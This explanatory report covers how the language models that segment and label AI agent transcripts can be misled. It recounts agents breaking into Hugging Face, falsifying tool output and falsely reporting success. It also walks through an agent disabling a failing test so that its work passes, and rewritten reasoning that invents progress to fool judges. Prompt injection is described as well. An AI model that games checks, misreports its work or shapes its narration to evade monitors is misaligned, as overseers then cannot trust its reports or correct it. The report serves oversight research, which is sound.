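# How AI agents can mislead the language models that segment and label their transcripts

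## How a language model divides an agent's run into labelled segments

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return. A transcript is the ordered record of one run. Few people have time to read a long transcript in full, so developers and auditors often use a second language model, a segmenter, to divide it into consecutive segments and give each a short label, such as "read the configuration files" or "ran the tests". A reviewer reads the labels and looks at the steps in a segment only if its label gives a reason to.

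Much of what the segmenter reads is the agent's own account of its work. Much of the rest is text that tools returned from files and web pages written by other people. Either kind of text can change the wording of a label or move a boundary, the point where one segment ends and the next begins. The reviewer may then never open the steps that mattered, even if nobody intended to mislead them.

### Why a model does the reading

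Language models are used to segment and label agent transcripts because the transcripts are long. A single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems. Transcripts are worth reading because they contain information that scores leave out. For example, when Transluce used its tool Docent to analyze attempts at InterCode, a benchmark of hacking ability, it found that software packages were missing from the test environment. Adding them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%.

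A much larger case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the record of what they did. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

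METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol went through every context window (the stretch of text a model takes in at once) twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. It listed the most relevant entries, with an explanation, a subcategory label where one applied and a rating from 1 to 5. Sol labelled single entries without dividing the transcripts into segments, so the steps between those entries got no description. Pattern-matching rules sorted the board's messages by type, while another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned messages to workstreams. Terra could not reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the benchmark's scorer, so METR merged the two categories.

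The investigators tried to spot-check all this, but the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators ended up deferring to them to a substantial extent. METR also reports that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. This observation isn't based on a controlled comparison, but it comes from people who had spent days with the output.

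### The parts of a transcript and who writes them

*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human-reviewed model judgments on agent runs, defines a trajectory (or transcript) as the combined list of user messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and tool outputs. The following table shows who writes each part, with the agent's messages split into working notes and final report.

| Part | Who writes it | Who else may have shaped it |
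|---|---|---|
| User message | The person or program that sets the task | Anyone whose text the user pastes in |
| Visible reasoning and progress notes | The agent | The user, or the author of a page the agent has read, where the agent repeats their claims |
| Tool call | The agent | The author of any text the agent copies into the call |
| Tool output | The tool, for example a shell or a browser | Whoever wrote the file, email or web page that the tool fetched, including the agent itself |
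| Final report | The agent | The same people as for the reasoning |

The agent's narration consists of its reasoning, progress notes and final report. A tool call is harder to classify because it runs a command that changes something but also contains text the agent chooses, such as file names, code comments and the message that goes with a saved change. The computer mostly ignores this text. Tool output can also contain the agent's own words, even though it looks like something the agent cannot write. For example, an agent can write a file at step 10 and read it back at step 50. Agents can also falsify tool output. METR estimated that they had falsified some in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests as far as the investigators could see.

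An agent may also state an idea that came from someone else. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user, then had a language model extract the key steps from the transcripts, each with an importance rating, a short summary and supporting quotations. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, the share of first-person attributions ("I think…") for the misleading suggestion more than doubled under the bad advice. The agents were presenting the user's idea as their own. A segmenter that reads such a passage in isolation would credit the agent with a hypothesis that the user supplied. The count deserves some caution because it comes from a model reading the agents' monologue.

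*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes a call that the agent proposes from a call that the system executes. If a gate, a check that runs before the action, stops the call, a reader who misses this distinction will describe something that never happened. The paper also separates the information available to the agent at a given step from what an outside assessor receives afterwards. The assessor has the completed log and sometimes information the agent never saw, such as a note that the benchmark's designers had planted a fault.

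### The segmentation task

A transcript is a sequence of $N$ steps, $T = (s_1, \ldots, s_N)$, where each step $s_t = (r_t, a_t, o_t)$ contains the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation. The segmenter returns a list of $K$ triples $(i_k, j_k, \ell_k)$, which give each segment's first step, last step and label. Every step belongs to exactly one segment, because the first segment starts at step 1, each later segment starts right after the previous one ends ($i_{k+1} = j_k + 1$), and the last segment ends at step $N$.

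A run of $N$ steps has $N-1$ gaps where a boundary could go, and so $2^{N-1}$ possible segmentations. For a run of 40 steps, that is about 550 billion. Most are unreasonable, but many are defensible, and the developer's instructions to the segmenter strongly influence which one it produces.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses the simplest rule, which requires no judgment. A segment starts with a user message and ends when the agent signals that it has finished. This rule divides a conversation with many requests, but it leaves a ten-hour run on a single request as one segment. Finer divisions require some idea of what the agent is doing. *Marathoner* (2026) prompts the model to start a new phase when the agent's main objective, strategy or type of work changes substantially, and not to create phases for individual commands. *HISR* (2026) prompts for many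 short segments, with at least four wherever possible. Both systems use the segments to compute training rewards. The two prompts could well divide the same run differently without either division being wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) and *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) don't use a language model at this stage, and instead derive phases from recorded tool calls by rule.

Some cuts are based on length rather than meaning. A run that exceeds the model's context window must be split into pieces, and a cut at a fixed length can separate an action from the observation that shows its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that evaluations of such fragments are hallucinated or unfairly harsh, and looks for safe places to split instead.

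*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) measures how well a reader can recover the boundaries between phases in coding agents' runs. Wei had the acting agent declare each new hypothesis about the cause of a bug as it adopted it, and each declaration opened a new phase. An annotator who could not see the declarations matched 24 of 40 boundaries, where random placement would have matched 11.5. A mechanical rule based on when the agent ran tests did no better than chance. When given the boundaries, a model also matched blocks of actions to the hypothesis behind them at more than twice the chance rate.

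So boundaries leave traces in the behaviour, but an outside reader still misses many of the boundaries. The natural standard for judging a segmenter is a reference segmentation, the boundaries and labels on which careful human readers of the full transcript agree. A segmenter can depart from this reference without anyone having misled it, so a departure alone does not show manipulation. Wei's design, which is meant for producing training data, would be an odd choice for oversight because the agent under review would draw the boundaries itself.

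### A working example: subgoals on a phone screen

*Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (Luo, Beechey and colleagues, 2026) describes a segmenter for agents that operate smartphone apps through the graphical user interface (GUI) by tapping, scrolling and typing. The system stores pieces of past runs so that an agent facing a similar screen can look up what worked before.

A run in this setting is an alternation of screenshots and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$; here $s$ stands for a screenshot, where above it stood for a whole step. A language model takes the full sequence of actions and returns segment boundaries. Each segment is a subgoal, one or more consecutive actions with a single intent, for example opening the search bar and submitting a query. The system keeps the first and last screenshots of the segment and throws away those in between. It then fills in four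 fields:

- *text*, a summary of what the subgoal was for;
- *effect*, one sentence on how the screen changed between the first screenshot and the last;
- *behaviour*, a short account of the actions, with the dominant pattern;
- *success*, which a language model acting as judge sets to yes, no or uncertain.

In one of the paper's examples, the subgoal is "Find Google Play Store", and the behaviour field records that the agent repeatedly scrolled through the app notification list looking for the store. In another attempt at the same subgoal, the agent behaved differently and succeeded. Both attempts have the same intent, so only the other fields distinguish them.

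The system then merges similar-looking screenshots into shared nodes of a graph and stores each subgoal as an arrow from its starting screen to its final one. When an agent later reaches a similar screen, the system adds the stored subgoals and their outcomes to the agent's prompt, including failed attempts. If a failed attempt were wrongly labelled a success, the system would therefore present it to future agents as an approach that worked.

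On 13 tasks from SPA-Bench, a benchmark for smartphone agents, the success rate rose from 34.19% without memory to 45.30% with it. We can infer little about the boundaries from this gain, because subgoals stored in a flat list without the graph gave 30.77%, which is worse than no memory. Luo and colleagues do not name the model that does the segmenting, print its prompt or compare its boundaries with those a person would draw.

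This design uses less of the agent's narration than most, because the model sets segment boundaries from the list of actions, without the agent's reasoning. Outsiders can still influence the effect field, because it is based on two screenshots, which show whatever text the app displays. Anything that appears and disappears in the middle of a segment can be recorded only in the behaviour summary.

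### Findings with citations

Docent, the Transluce tool, is used for more than segmentation. A user asks a question about a collection of runs, such as why one model version does worse than another, and gets a report. Transluce says the report cites every run behind each claim. The reader can therefore trace a claim back to the runs that produced it, which a bare list of labels doesn't allow.

The report comes from a plan with two kinds of steps. Query steps select and group records by fixed rules. Reading steps send text to a language model, making one call for each row the query returned. In Transluce's example, a query picks 100 transcripts, a reading step makes 100 calls to produce one result per transcript, and a final call clusters all 100 results.

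That last call, the clustering step, does not receive the transcripts. According to Transluce, a step can cite only the items passed directly into it, and citations do not carry through from earlier steps. If the first reader accepted an agent's claim that a repair had worked, the clustering step receives that claim as a finding, and a human has to go back through the plan to reach the transcript. Users can require their own approval before a reading step runs, or make approval automatic. Because approval comes before the model has read anything, users can check only the question and the inputs. Citations also don't help with omissions, because they lead to evidence for what the report contains. If no reader flagged one of the agent's actions, the report has no claim about it to cite evidence for.

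### Honest error, planted text and deception

Suppose an agent writes "all tests pass" when three failed. It may have misread a long output. A file it opened may have contained a false test result or an instruction to report success. Or the agent may have seen the failures and written the sentence anyway. The segmenter receives the same words in each case and may produce the same wrong label, but the remedy depends on the cause.

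Honest errors are common enough to have their own benchmarks. *AgentHallu* (2026) collects runs in which an agent went wrong, and the task is to identify the step responsible. Its categories include planning errors that introduce nonexistent or misleading facts. To keep the set difficult, *AgentHallu* retained runs on which four language models, including GPT-5, disagreed. It therefore gives no rate for ordinary runs, but it shows that capable models can disagree about where the same run went wrong.

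Text from an outsider is different because it is written to have an effect, usually through prompt injection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes prompt injection as text in a data source, such as an email, a search result or a web page, that addresses the AI agent and gives it instructions where a reader would expect ordinary content. Planted text can mislead the segmenter in two ways. It can deceive the agent, which then sincerely repeats the falsehood in its narration, or the segmenter can read it directly in the tool output.

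*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in agents, defines deliberate deception as false or misleading statements or actions that misrepresent the situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. What the agent expresses must also conflict with either the information it had or the true state of its environment. In the benchmark's example, an agent claims that a download succeeded after the tool has reported that the file does not exist. An honest mistake can also conflict with the true state of the environment, so only the requirement about objectives separates deception from error, and objectives are the hardest thing to infer from a transcript.

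An assessor can more easily establish what the agent had seen. If the tool had already returned an error, the claim of success contradicts the agent's own information. If the contrary evidence exists only in metadata that the assessor received later, the agent may have been sincere. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* distinguishes the agent's view from the assessor's view, which helps to tell these two cases apart. Over many runs, honest errors should also cluster where the task is difficult, while a deceptive agent has most reason to misdescribe the steps a reviewer would object to.

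A label can also be wrong when nothing in the transcript is misleading. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists mislabelling a transcript as one way agents misbehave, and in that case the labelling model is at fault.

### Direct evidence and its substitutes

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether an agent or an outsider can manipulate a transcript segmenter. Such an experiment could compare two versions of a transcript that differ only in the text under study, with every action and result unchanged, and count the boundaries and labels that change. Without one, the evidence has to come from models that do related work.

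Agent judges are the systems most similar to segmenters. They read a transcript, often of the same kind a segmenter would read, and decide whether the agent did its task or broke a rule. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the recorded thoughts of web agents, for example to describe progress that had not occurred, and gave the results to such judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also edits agent transcripts, but its edits push the run towards breaking or satisfying a rubric, so the correct verdict is supposed to change. In a paired test, the correct verdict stays the same, and any change in the judge's verdict is an error.

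A judge gives a verdict on the whole run, while a segmenter divides the run into segments and labels each one. We can therefore infer something about labels from results on verdicts, but nothing about where the boundaries fall. It is also unclear whether judges or segmenters are easier to mislead. A segmenter may be easier because a label may rest on only five or six steps, so a false sentence has less evidence to outweigh. But a segmenter has to describe what happened, and a claim of success is less relevant to a description than to a grade.

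Code reviewers are models that read a proposed change to a program and approve it or raise objections. Like segmenters, they read an author's work together with the author's own description of it. That description appears in the code's comments and names, and in the message accompanying the change. But their input is much shorter than a transcript and usually has no sequence of events to divide.

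Log summarizers condense the records of computer systems for security staff. Those records contain text from outsiders but no reasoning by an agent, so they are useful for studying how planted text misleads a summarizer but poorly suited to studying how an agent's own narration does. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that summarizing such logs is considerably more vulnerable than classifying them, because a summarizer also decides what to leave out and how to phrase doubt. A segmenter that picks each label from a fixed list is more like the classifier, while one that writes its own labels, as segmenters for long runs tend to do, is more like the summarizer.

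## How a wrong boundary or label hides an action from the reviewer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a date parser, the code that turns text such as "3 March 2026" into a date the computer can use. The agent takes 12 steps and ends by committing its work (saving the change to the project's history). The following table compares the reference segmentation of this run with a misled segmenter's output.

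| Steps | What the agent does | Reference label | Misled segmenter's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Reads the bug report, the code and the tests | "investigate date bug" | "investigate date bug" |
| 5–6 | Edits the parser and tests it; one test fails | "edit and test parser" | "fix parser and verify" (steps 5–8) |
| 7–8 | Disables the failing test and reruns the others | "disable failing test and rerun" | |
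| 9–12 | Documents the change and commits it | "document and commit" | "document and commit" |

The reference boundaries fall after steps 4, 6 and 8. The misled segmenter omits the boundary after step 6, so steps 5–8 share a label. A reviewer who reads only the segmenter's three labels sees an ordinary repair and has no reason to suspect that the tests pass because the agent disabled one of them.

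Disabling a test is sometimes right, since the test may be out of date. But most developers would want to make that decision themselves, or at least know about it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls choices like this "consequential decisions". They may be reasonable, but they affect the task's goals or the meaning of its result, so the user should be able to check them.

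### Errors in boundaries and labels

Researchers have long divided news broadcasts and articles into segments, and they have names for the basic boundary errors. *Measuring Cross-Text Cohesion for Segmentation Similarity Scoring* (Ocampo Diaz and Ouyang, 2024) lists deletion, which merges two segments, insertion, which splits one, and transposition, which shifts a boundary. A label can also be false, or true but too vague to be useful.

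In the example, the misled segmenter merges steps 5–8 into one segment. The merge alone does little harm, because the reviewer would still learn what happened if the label were "edit parser, disable failing test, rerun". A merge hides a notable step when the step becomes part of a longer, routine segment and the label describes only the routine part.

An extra boundary can separate steps that make sense only together. If it falls between an agent's edit to a test file and the test run that follows, the labels could be "edit test file" and "run tests, all pass". Both are true, but the reviewer no longer sees that the passing result depended on the edit.

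In a shift, the segmenter finds the right number of boundaries but puts one in the wrong place. For example, the reviewer needs to see that the agent disabled the test in step 7. If the boundary after step 6 moves to after step 7, that action becomes the last step of the parser repair, and the rerun appears on its own as a successful check.

A label can be false even when the boundaries are right, for example if steps 7–8 are labeled "fix remaining test failure". People do accept such false entries. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

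Some labels are based on an agent's instructions rather than its actions. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a working segmenter from the UK government's AI Security Institute that divides a long run into phases, labels them and displays them on a timeline. It also labels sub-agents, the helpers to which a main agent hands parts of its work, using the instructions the main agent gave them. The developers warn that a sub-agent may have done something different. In their demonstration run, sub-agents produced 89% of about 13 million tokens, so such a mismatch could affect most of the record.

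Finally, the label "work on tests" would be accurate for steps 7–8 but would give a reviewer no reason to look at them. Vague labels like this are more likely when the list of labels is fixed. In Transect, the user defines the phase labels in advance for a whole family of evaluations, which makes runs comparable. But if the list has no category for weakening a test, the segmenter has to label steps 7–8 as something like "testing". Asking several models to vote would not help, because they would all choose from the same list. Pilditch and colleagues note more generally that agreement between models doesn't show that a label is correct.

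### How an error spreads to higher-level summaries

Long runs often need more than one layer of summary. Suppose the date parser bug is one of 40 bugs that the agent fixes in a day. One model summarises the misled segmenter's labels as "Found the cause of the date bug, fixed and verified the parser, committed the change." Another model summarises 40 such accounts as "40 bugs fixed and verified." Both models summarise their input correctly, but neither input mentions the disabled test.

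Even an accurate label at the bottom layer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will learn about the disabled test, because every summary leaves things out. Suppose each layer of summary keeps the mention of the test with probability 0.8. The mention then survives two layers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under the misleading label, the probability is 0 because there is no mention to keep.

Errors also distort counts and comparisons. Transect sets its labels beside the number of tokens the agent used, so that a reviewer can see where the effort went. With the wrong labels in the example, the tokens the agent used to disable a test would count as verification.

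Conclusions about what an agent did *not* do are especially sensitive to merges. In Transect's demonstration, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine learning paper. Pilditch and colleagues found that it concentrated on operational work and on writing the manuscript, with little evidence of a sustained stage of generating hypotheses. They may well be right, but the timeline would have looked much the same if the segmenter had merged short stretches of hypothesis generation into longer phases of running experiments. A reviewer can check for this because Transect links each label to the transcript turns behind it. In the date parser example, however, "40 bugs fixed and verified" doesn't indicate which of the 40 links to follow.

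### Whether reviewers look below the summary

These errors matter more because reviewers don't routinely read the steps themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's explanations and change summaries. One developer described looking over a summary and concluding that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

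The date parser run would pass all of these checks because its plan was sensible, the remaining tests passed and the summary was in order. Tests can miss a change in behaviour even when nobody disables them. For one part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to programs. Each change broke behaviour described in the program's documentation, yet the existing tests still passed when it was made alone.

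Unlike interviewees who relied on shortcuts, one developer reads and approves every line because colleagues depend on knowing exactly how the code works. The interviews took place in mid-2025. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and most delegated fairly small tasks. Reading every line gets harder as runs get longer, so developers probably rely on summaries more now.

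Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed reviewers in three studies with 12 people each. Magentic-UI lists the agent's actions and can collapse groups of them under short summaries, much as a segmenter would. In the first study, many participants focused on the final result, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. One task was to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

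The second study compared ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised that the agent's answer was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. A list of segment labels is closer to the flowchart, since it also presents a run as a series of sensible steps.

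For the third study, the researchers built a checklist showing which requirements the agent had met. They filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. This is the closest available evidence on how an error in a low-level record carries into a top-level summary. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The study had so few participants that the true effect on confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

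### Pk and WindowDiff

Researchers usually evaluate a segmenter by comparing its boundaries with a reference segmentation. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), a survey, names F1, Pk and WindowDiff as the most common measures.

F1 combines precision, the share of the segmenter's boundaries that are correct, with recall, the share of the reference boundaries that it finds. In the date parser run, the misled segmenter places two of the three reference boundaries and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. F1 counts a boundary as wrong even if it is only one step off.

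Pk gives partial credit. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty used it in *Statistical Models for Text Segmentation* (1999) to evaluate programs that divide streams of news into separate stories. One takes every pair of steps that are $k$ apart and asks whether the two steps belong to the same segment. Pk is the share of pairs for which the segmenter and the reference give different answers:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k}\big[\,\delta_{\text{ref}}(i,i+k)\neq\delta_{\text{seg}}(i,i+k)\,\big]$$

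Here $N$ is the number of steps, $\delta(i,j)$ is 1 if steps $i$ and $j$ are in the same segment and 0 otherwise, and the square bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true. A perfect segmentation scores 0. (Some passages of the 1999 paper run the scale the other way, with 1 as perfect.)

Beeferman and colleagues set $k$ to half the average length of a reference segment, so that a program can't get a good score by placing boundaries everywhere, nowhere or at random. Each of these strategies scores about 0.5. The four reference segments of the date parser run average 3 steps, and half of that, 1.5, rounds up to $k = 2$. On this short run, a segmenter that placed no boundaries would score 0.6, and one that placed a boundary after every step would score 0.4.

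Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, found several faults in Pk. A missed boundary costs about twice as much as a false one. In one of their simulations, segmentations that missed half the boundaries scored 0.245, while segmentations with about the same number of false boundaries scored 0.128. Some errors near a true boundary cost nothing, because Pk records only whether two steps are in different segments and ignores how many boundaries lie between them. Their alternative, WindowDiff, compares the number of boundaries:

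$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k}\big[\,b_{\text{ref}}(i,i+k)\neq b_{\text{seg}}(i,i+k)\,\big]$$

where $b(i,j)$ is the number of boundaries between steps $i$ and $j$. In the same simulation, WindowDiff gave nearly equal scores for missed and false boundaries, 0.245 and 0.240. It isn't obvious that a reviewer of agents should want this equality. A missed boundary can hide an action, while a false one often costs only a little extra reading.

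The date parser run has 12 steps, so with $k = 2$ there are 10 windows: steps 1 to 3, steps 2 to 4, and so on through steps 10 to 12. The missing boundary after step 6 affects only the windows that span it, steps 5 to 7 and steps 6 to 8. The reference has one boundary in each of these windows, and the misled segmenter placed none. The two segmentations agree on the other eight windows, so Pk and WindowDiff are both 2/10, or 0.2.

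Now suppose a different segmenter keeps the boundary after step 6 but drops the one after step 4. It returns "investigate and edit parser" for steps 1–6, "disable failing test and rerun" for steps 7–8, and "document and commit" for the rest. This merge is harmless because the disabled test still has its own segment and an accurate label. The windows that disagree are now 3 to 5 and 4 to 6, so both measures again give 0.2, and F1 is still 0.8.

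The following table adds three other errors from the example.

| Error | Boundaries after steps | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge that hides the disabled test | 4, 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless merge of investigation and repair | 6, 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shift that moves the disabling into the repair | 4, 7, 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Split between the disabling and the rerun | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
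| Correct boundaries, false label for steps 7–8 | 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 |

Pk scores the shift better than the harmless merge, even though the shift puts the disabled test inside the repair. Pk also gives the split a perfect score. WindowDiff treats all four boundary errors alike. Neither measure takes labels into account, so a false label doesn't affect the score.

Making the measure depend on the text does not solve this. Ocampo Diaz and Ouyang propose a measure that uses word embeddings (numerical representations of word meaning) to estimate how closely related two merged segments are. It gives a smaller penalty for merging closely related segments, and its scores match human judgments of similarity better than those of older measures. But editing a parser and disabling one of its tests use much of the same vocabulary, so the merge that hides the disabled test would probably count as a mild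 error.

### The chance that a reviewer opens the right segment

Pevzner and Hearst observe that how much a segmentation error matters depends on what people use the segments for, and that some researchers therefore measure the effect on the final application. For oversight, a better measure is the probability that a reviewer who sees the labels opens the segment containing the important step.

Suppose that in the date parser run, 90 of 100 reviewers open the segment "disable failing test and rerun", but only 20 of 100 open "fix parser and verify". A merge that replaces the first label with the second lowers the chance of inspection from 0.9 to 0.2. The harmless merge keeps the label for steps 7–8, so the chance should remain close to 0.9. Pk and WindowDiff score the two merges identically despite this difference. A merged segment with the accurate label "edit parser, disable failing test,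 rerun" would also have a high chance of inspection, even though its boundaries differ from the reference.

This makes the measure depend less on a single correct segmentation, which helps because human readers often disagree about where boundaries belong. They still have to agree on which steps are important. If a run has several important steps, one can average the chances, giving more weight to more serious actions.

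A segmenter could get a perfect score on the chance of inspection by labelling every segment "check this carefully", at least until reviewers learned to ignore the label. The chance of inspection should therefore be reported with the share of all steps that reviewers read. Measuring it also requires actual reviewers, which makes it much more expensive than Pk. Different groups of reviewers should see the different labels, because a reviewer who has already found the disabled test can't judge the same run afresh.

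A reviewer who opens a segment may still miss the problem in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. The chance that a reviewer finds the problem is therefore the chance that they open the segment multiplied by the chance that they then notice the problem. If, again with an invented figure, 80% of those who open the segment recognise what happened, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the accurate label and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the misleading one. The second figure may be too high, because a reviewer who expects to see a verified repair may read the steps less critically.

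### The paired test and the flip rate

The segmenter might have missed the disabled test in the date parser run regardless of what the note at step 7 said. We can check this with a paired test, which uses two versions of the transcript that differ only in the text under study. Here, one version could contain a plain note at step 7 and the other a misleading one. If the segmenter's label is worse for the version with the misleading note, the note is the likely cause.

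The flip rate summarises many such pairs. Call a label adverse if it tells the reviewer about the notable action, and favourable if it makes the segment sound routine. The flip rate is the share of correct adverse labels that become favourable when only the text under study changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\sum_i a_i f_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

For pair $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the label is adverse and correct in the plain version, and $f_i$ is 1 if the label is favourable in the changed version. Otherwise each is 0. Because boundaries can move between versions, the comparison must use the label of whichever segment contains the same step in each version, which is step 7 for the date parser. A change from "disable failing test and rerun" to "fix parser and verify" is a flip, even though the second label covers more steps.

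Suppose someone tests 50 pairs. The segmenter gives a correct adverse label in the plain version of 40, and 10 of those labels become favourable in the changed version. The flip rate is 10/40, or 25%. It excludes the 10 pairs in which the segmenter missed the action even in the plain version. A segmenter that detects only the most blatant actions could therefore have a low flip rate and still be poor, so any report of the flip rate should include the number of initial misses.

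Language models can also label the same transcript differently from one run to the next, as Pilditch and colleagues note about the models in Transect. To allow for this, one can run the segmenter twice on the plain version and count the labels that change. If 2 of the 40 change, the background rate is 5%, and the misleading text accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points.

*Gaming the Judge* measured flips of this kind in agent judges. For a segmenter, it helps to record whether the boundary moved with each flip or only the wording changed, because a stricter rule about where segments begin could prevent the first kind of error but not the second.

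## How the agent's narration moves labels and boundaries

A label describes what a stretch of work was for, and an agent's narration often includes that description, while its actions usually don't. In an example from *Gaming the Judge*, the log records an action only as a click on page element 147. A reader needs the screenshot or the agent's thought to learn that this element is a "Go" button that runs a map search. A segmenter can turn the thought into a label almost word for word, but it has to interpret the click.

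Developers' instructions often steer the segmenter towards the narration as well. *HISR* has its model start a new segment when the agent's "high-level intention" clearly changes, and includes the agent's thoughts in the model's input. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which compares how different models carry out the same task, has a model label the intent of each thought and each reply. *Marathoner* uses a more restrictive prompt, which tells the model not to infer achievements that the trajectory does not support. But the agent's claims are part of the trajectory, so a model could follow this rule and still report an achievement supported only by those claims.

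Models do need the narration. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, had GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5 name the faulty step in 311 runs of an agent that plays a text-based household game. Each run had 30 steps, and the benchmark's developers had caused one error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step. With the full transcript, the three models named the right step in 56% to 59% of runs. Without the agent's reasoning, their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. Some of this drop occurred because errors could be in the reasoning itself. In one run, for example, the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one, so removing that sentence also removes most of the error.

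### Rewritten reasoning and agent judges

*Gaming the Judge*, published in January 2026, tests whether narration alone can change a reader's conclusion. The researchers used 800 runs by web agents, 300 from an existing benchmark and 500 of their own. Nine models that read text and images judged whether each run had succeeded, based on the task, the agent's actions and thoughts, and the screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the agent's thoughts in five ways, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Each new thought could draw only on what had happened up to that step.

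This is a paired test, and the researchers measured what they call the judgment flip rate:

$$\text{JFR}(J,s)=\Pr\big[\,J(\tilde{T}_s)=\text{success}\;\big|\;J(T)=\text{failure}\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the judge, $T$ is the original run and $\tilde{T}_s$ is the same run after a rewrite of type $s$. The researchers count only failure verdicts that were correct, so this is the flip rate defined earlier, with verdicts in place of labels. They also report the rise in the false positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that the judge marks as successful.

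Two of the five types changed only the style, making the agent sound either more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that had not occurred, or redefining the task so that the agent's actions would satisfy it. Invented progress raised false positives the most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, an open model. A confident style typically added 5 to 10 points, and a careful style had the smallest effect.

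The judges differed widely. The table below shows the rises for four of them, in percentage points. The last column shows the rise when the judge's prompt included a warning about the agent's thoughts.

| Judge | False positives with original thoughts | Rise under invented progress | Rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
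| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

A rise of 7.5 points more than doubles o4-mini's error rate. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 29% to 56%, a relative increase of 94%. The paper's headline figure, a rise of "up to 90%", is also relative. GPT-4o had correctly failed about 71% of these runs at first, and 41.8% of those verdicts flipped, which comes to about 30 points. The net rise is slightly smaller because a few verdicts changed in the opposite direction.

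A judge's accuracy on the original runs was a poor guide to how well it resisted misleading narration. All nine judges had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.88 on those runs, but their false positive rates rose by very different amounts when the narration was misleading. A developer who picks a segmenter for its accuracy on honest transcripts may therefore learn little about how it handles misleading ones.

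When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positives by 17.5 points and flipped 32.7% of its correct failure verdicts, so the screenshots were not the main weakness. This matters for segmenters because they read mostly text.

A judge can overlook evidence in the log when the agent's thoughts contradict it. In one run, the task was to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked 31 March. Given the original thoughts, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the wrong date and failed the run. In the rewritten thoughts, the agent claimed to have selected 30 March, and the same model passed the run, although the log still contained the click on 31 March.

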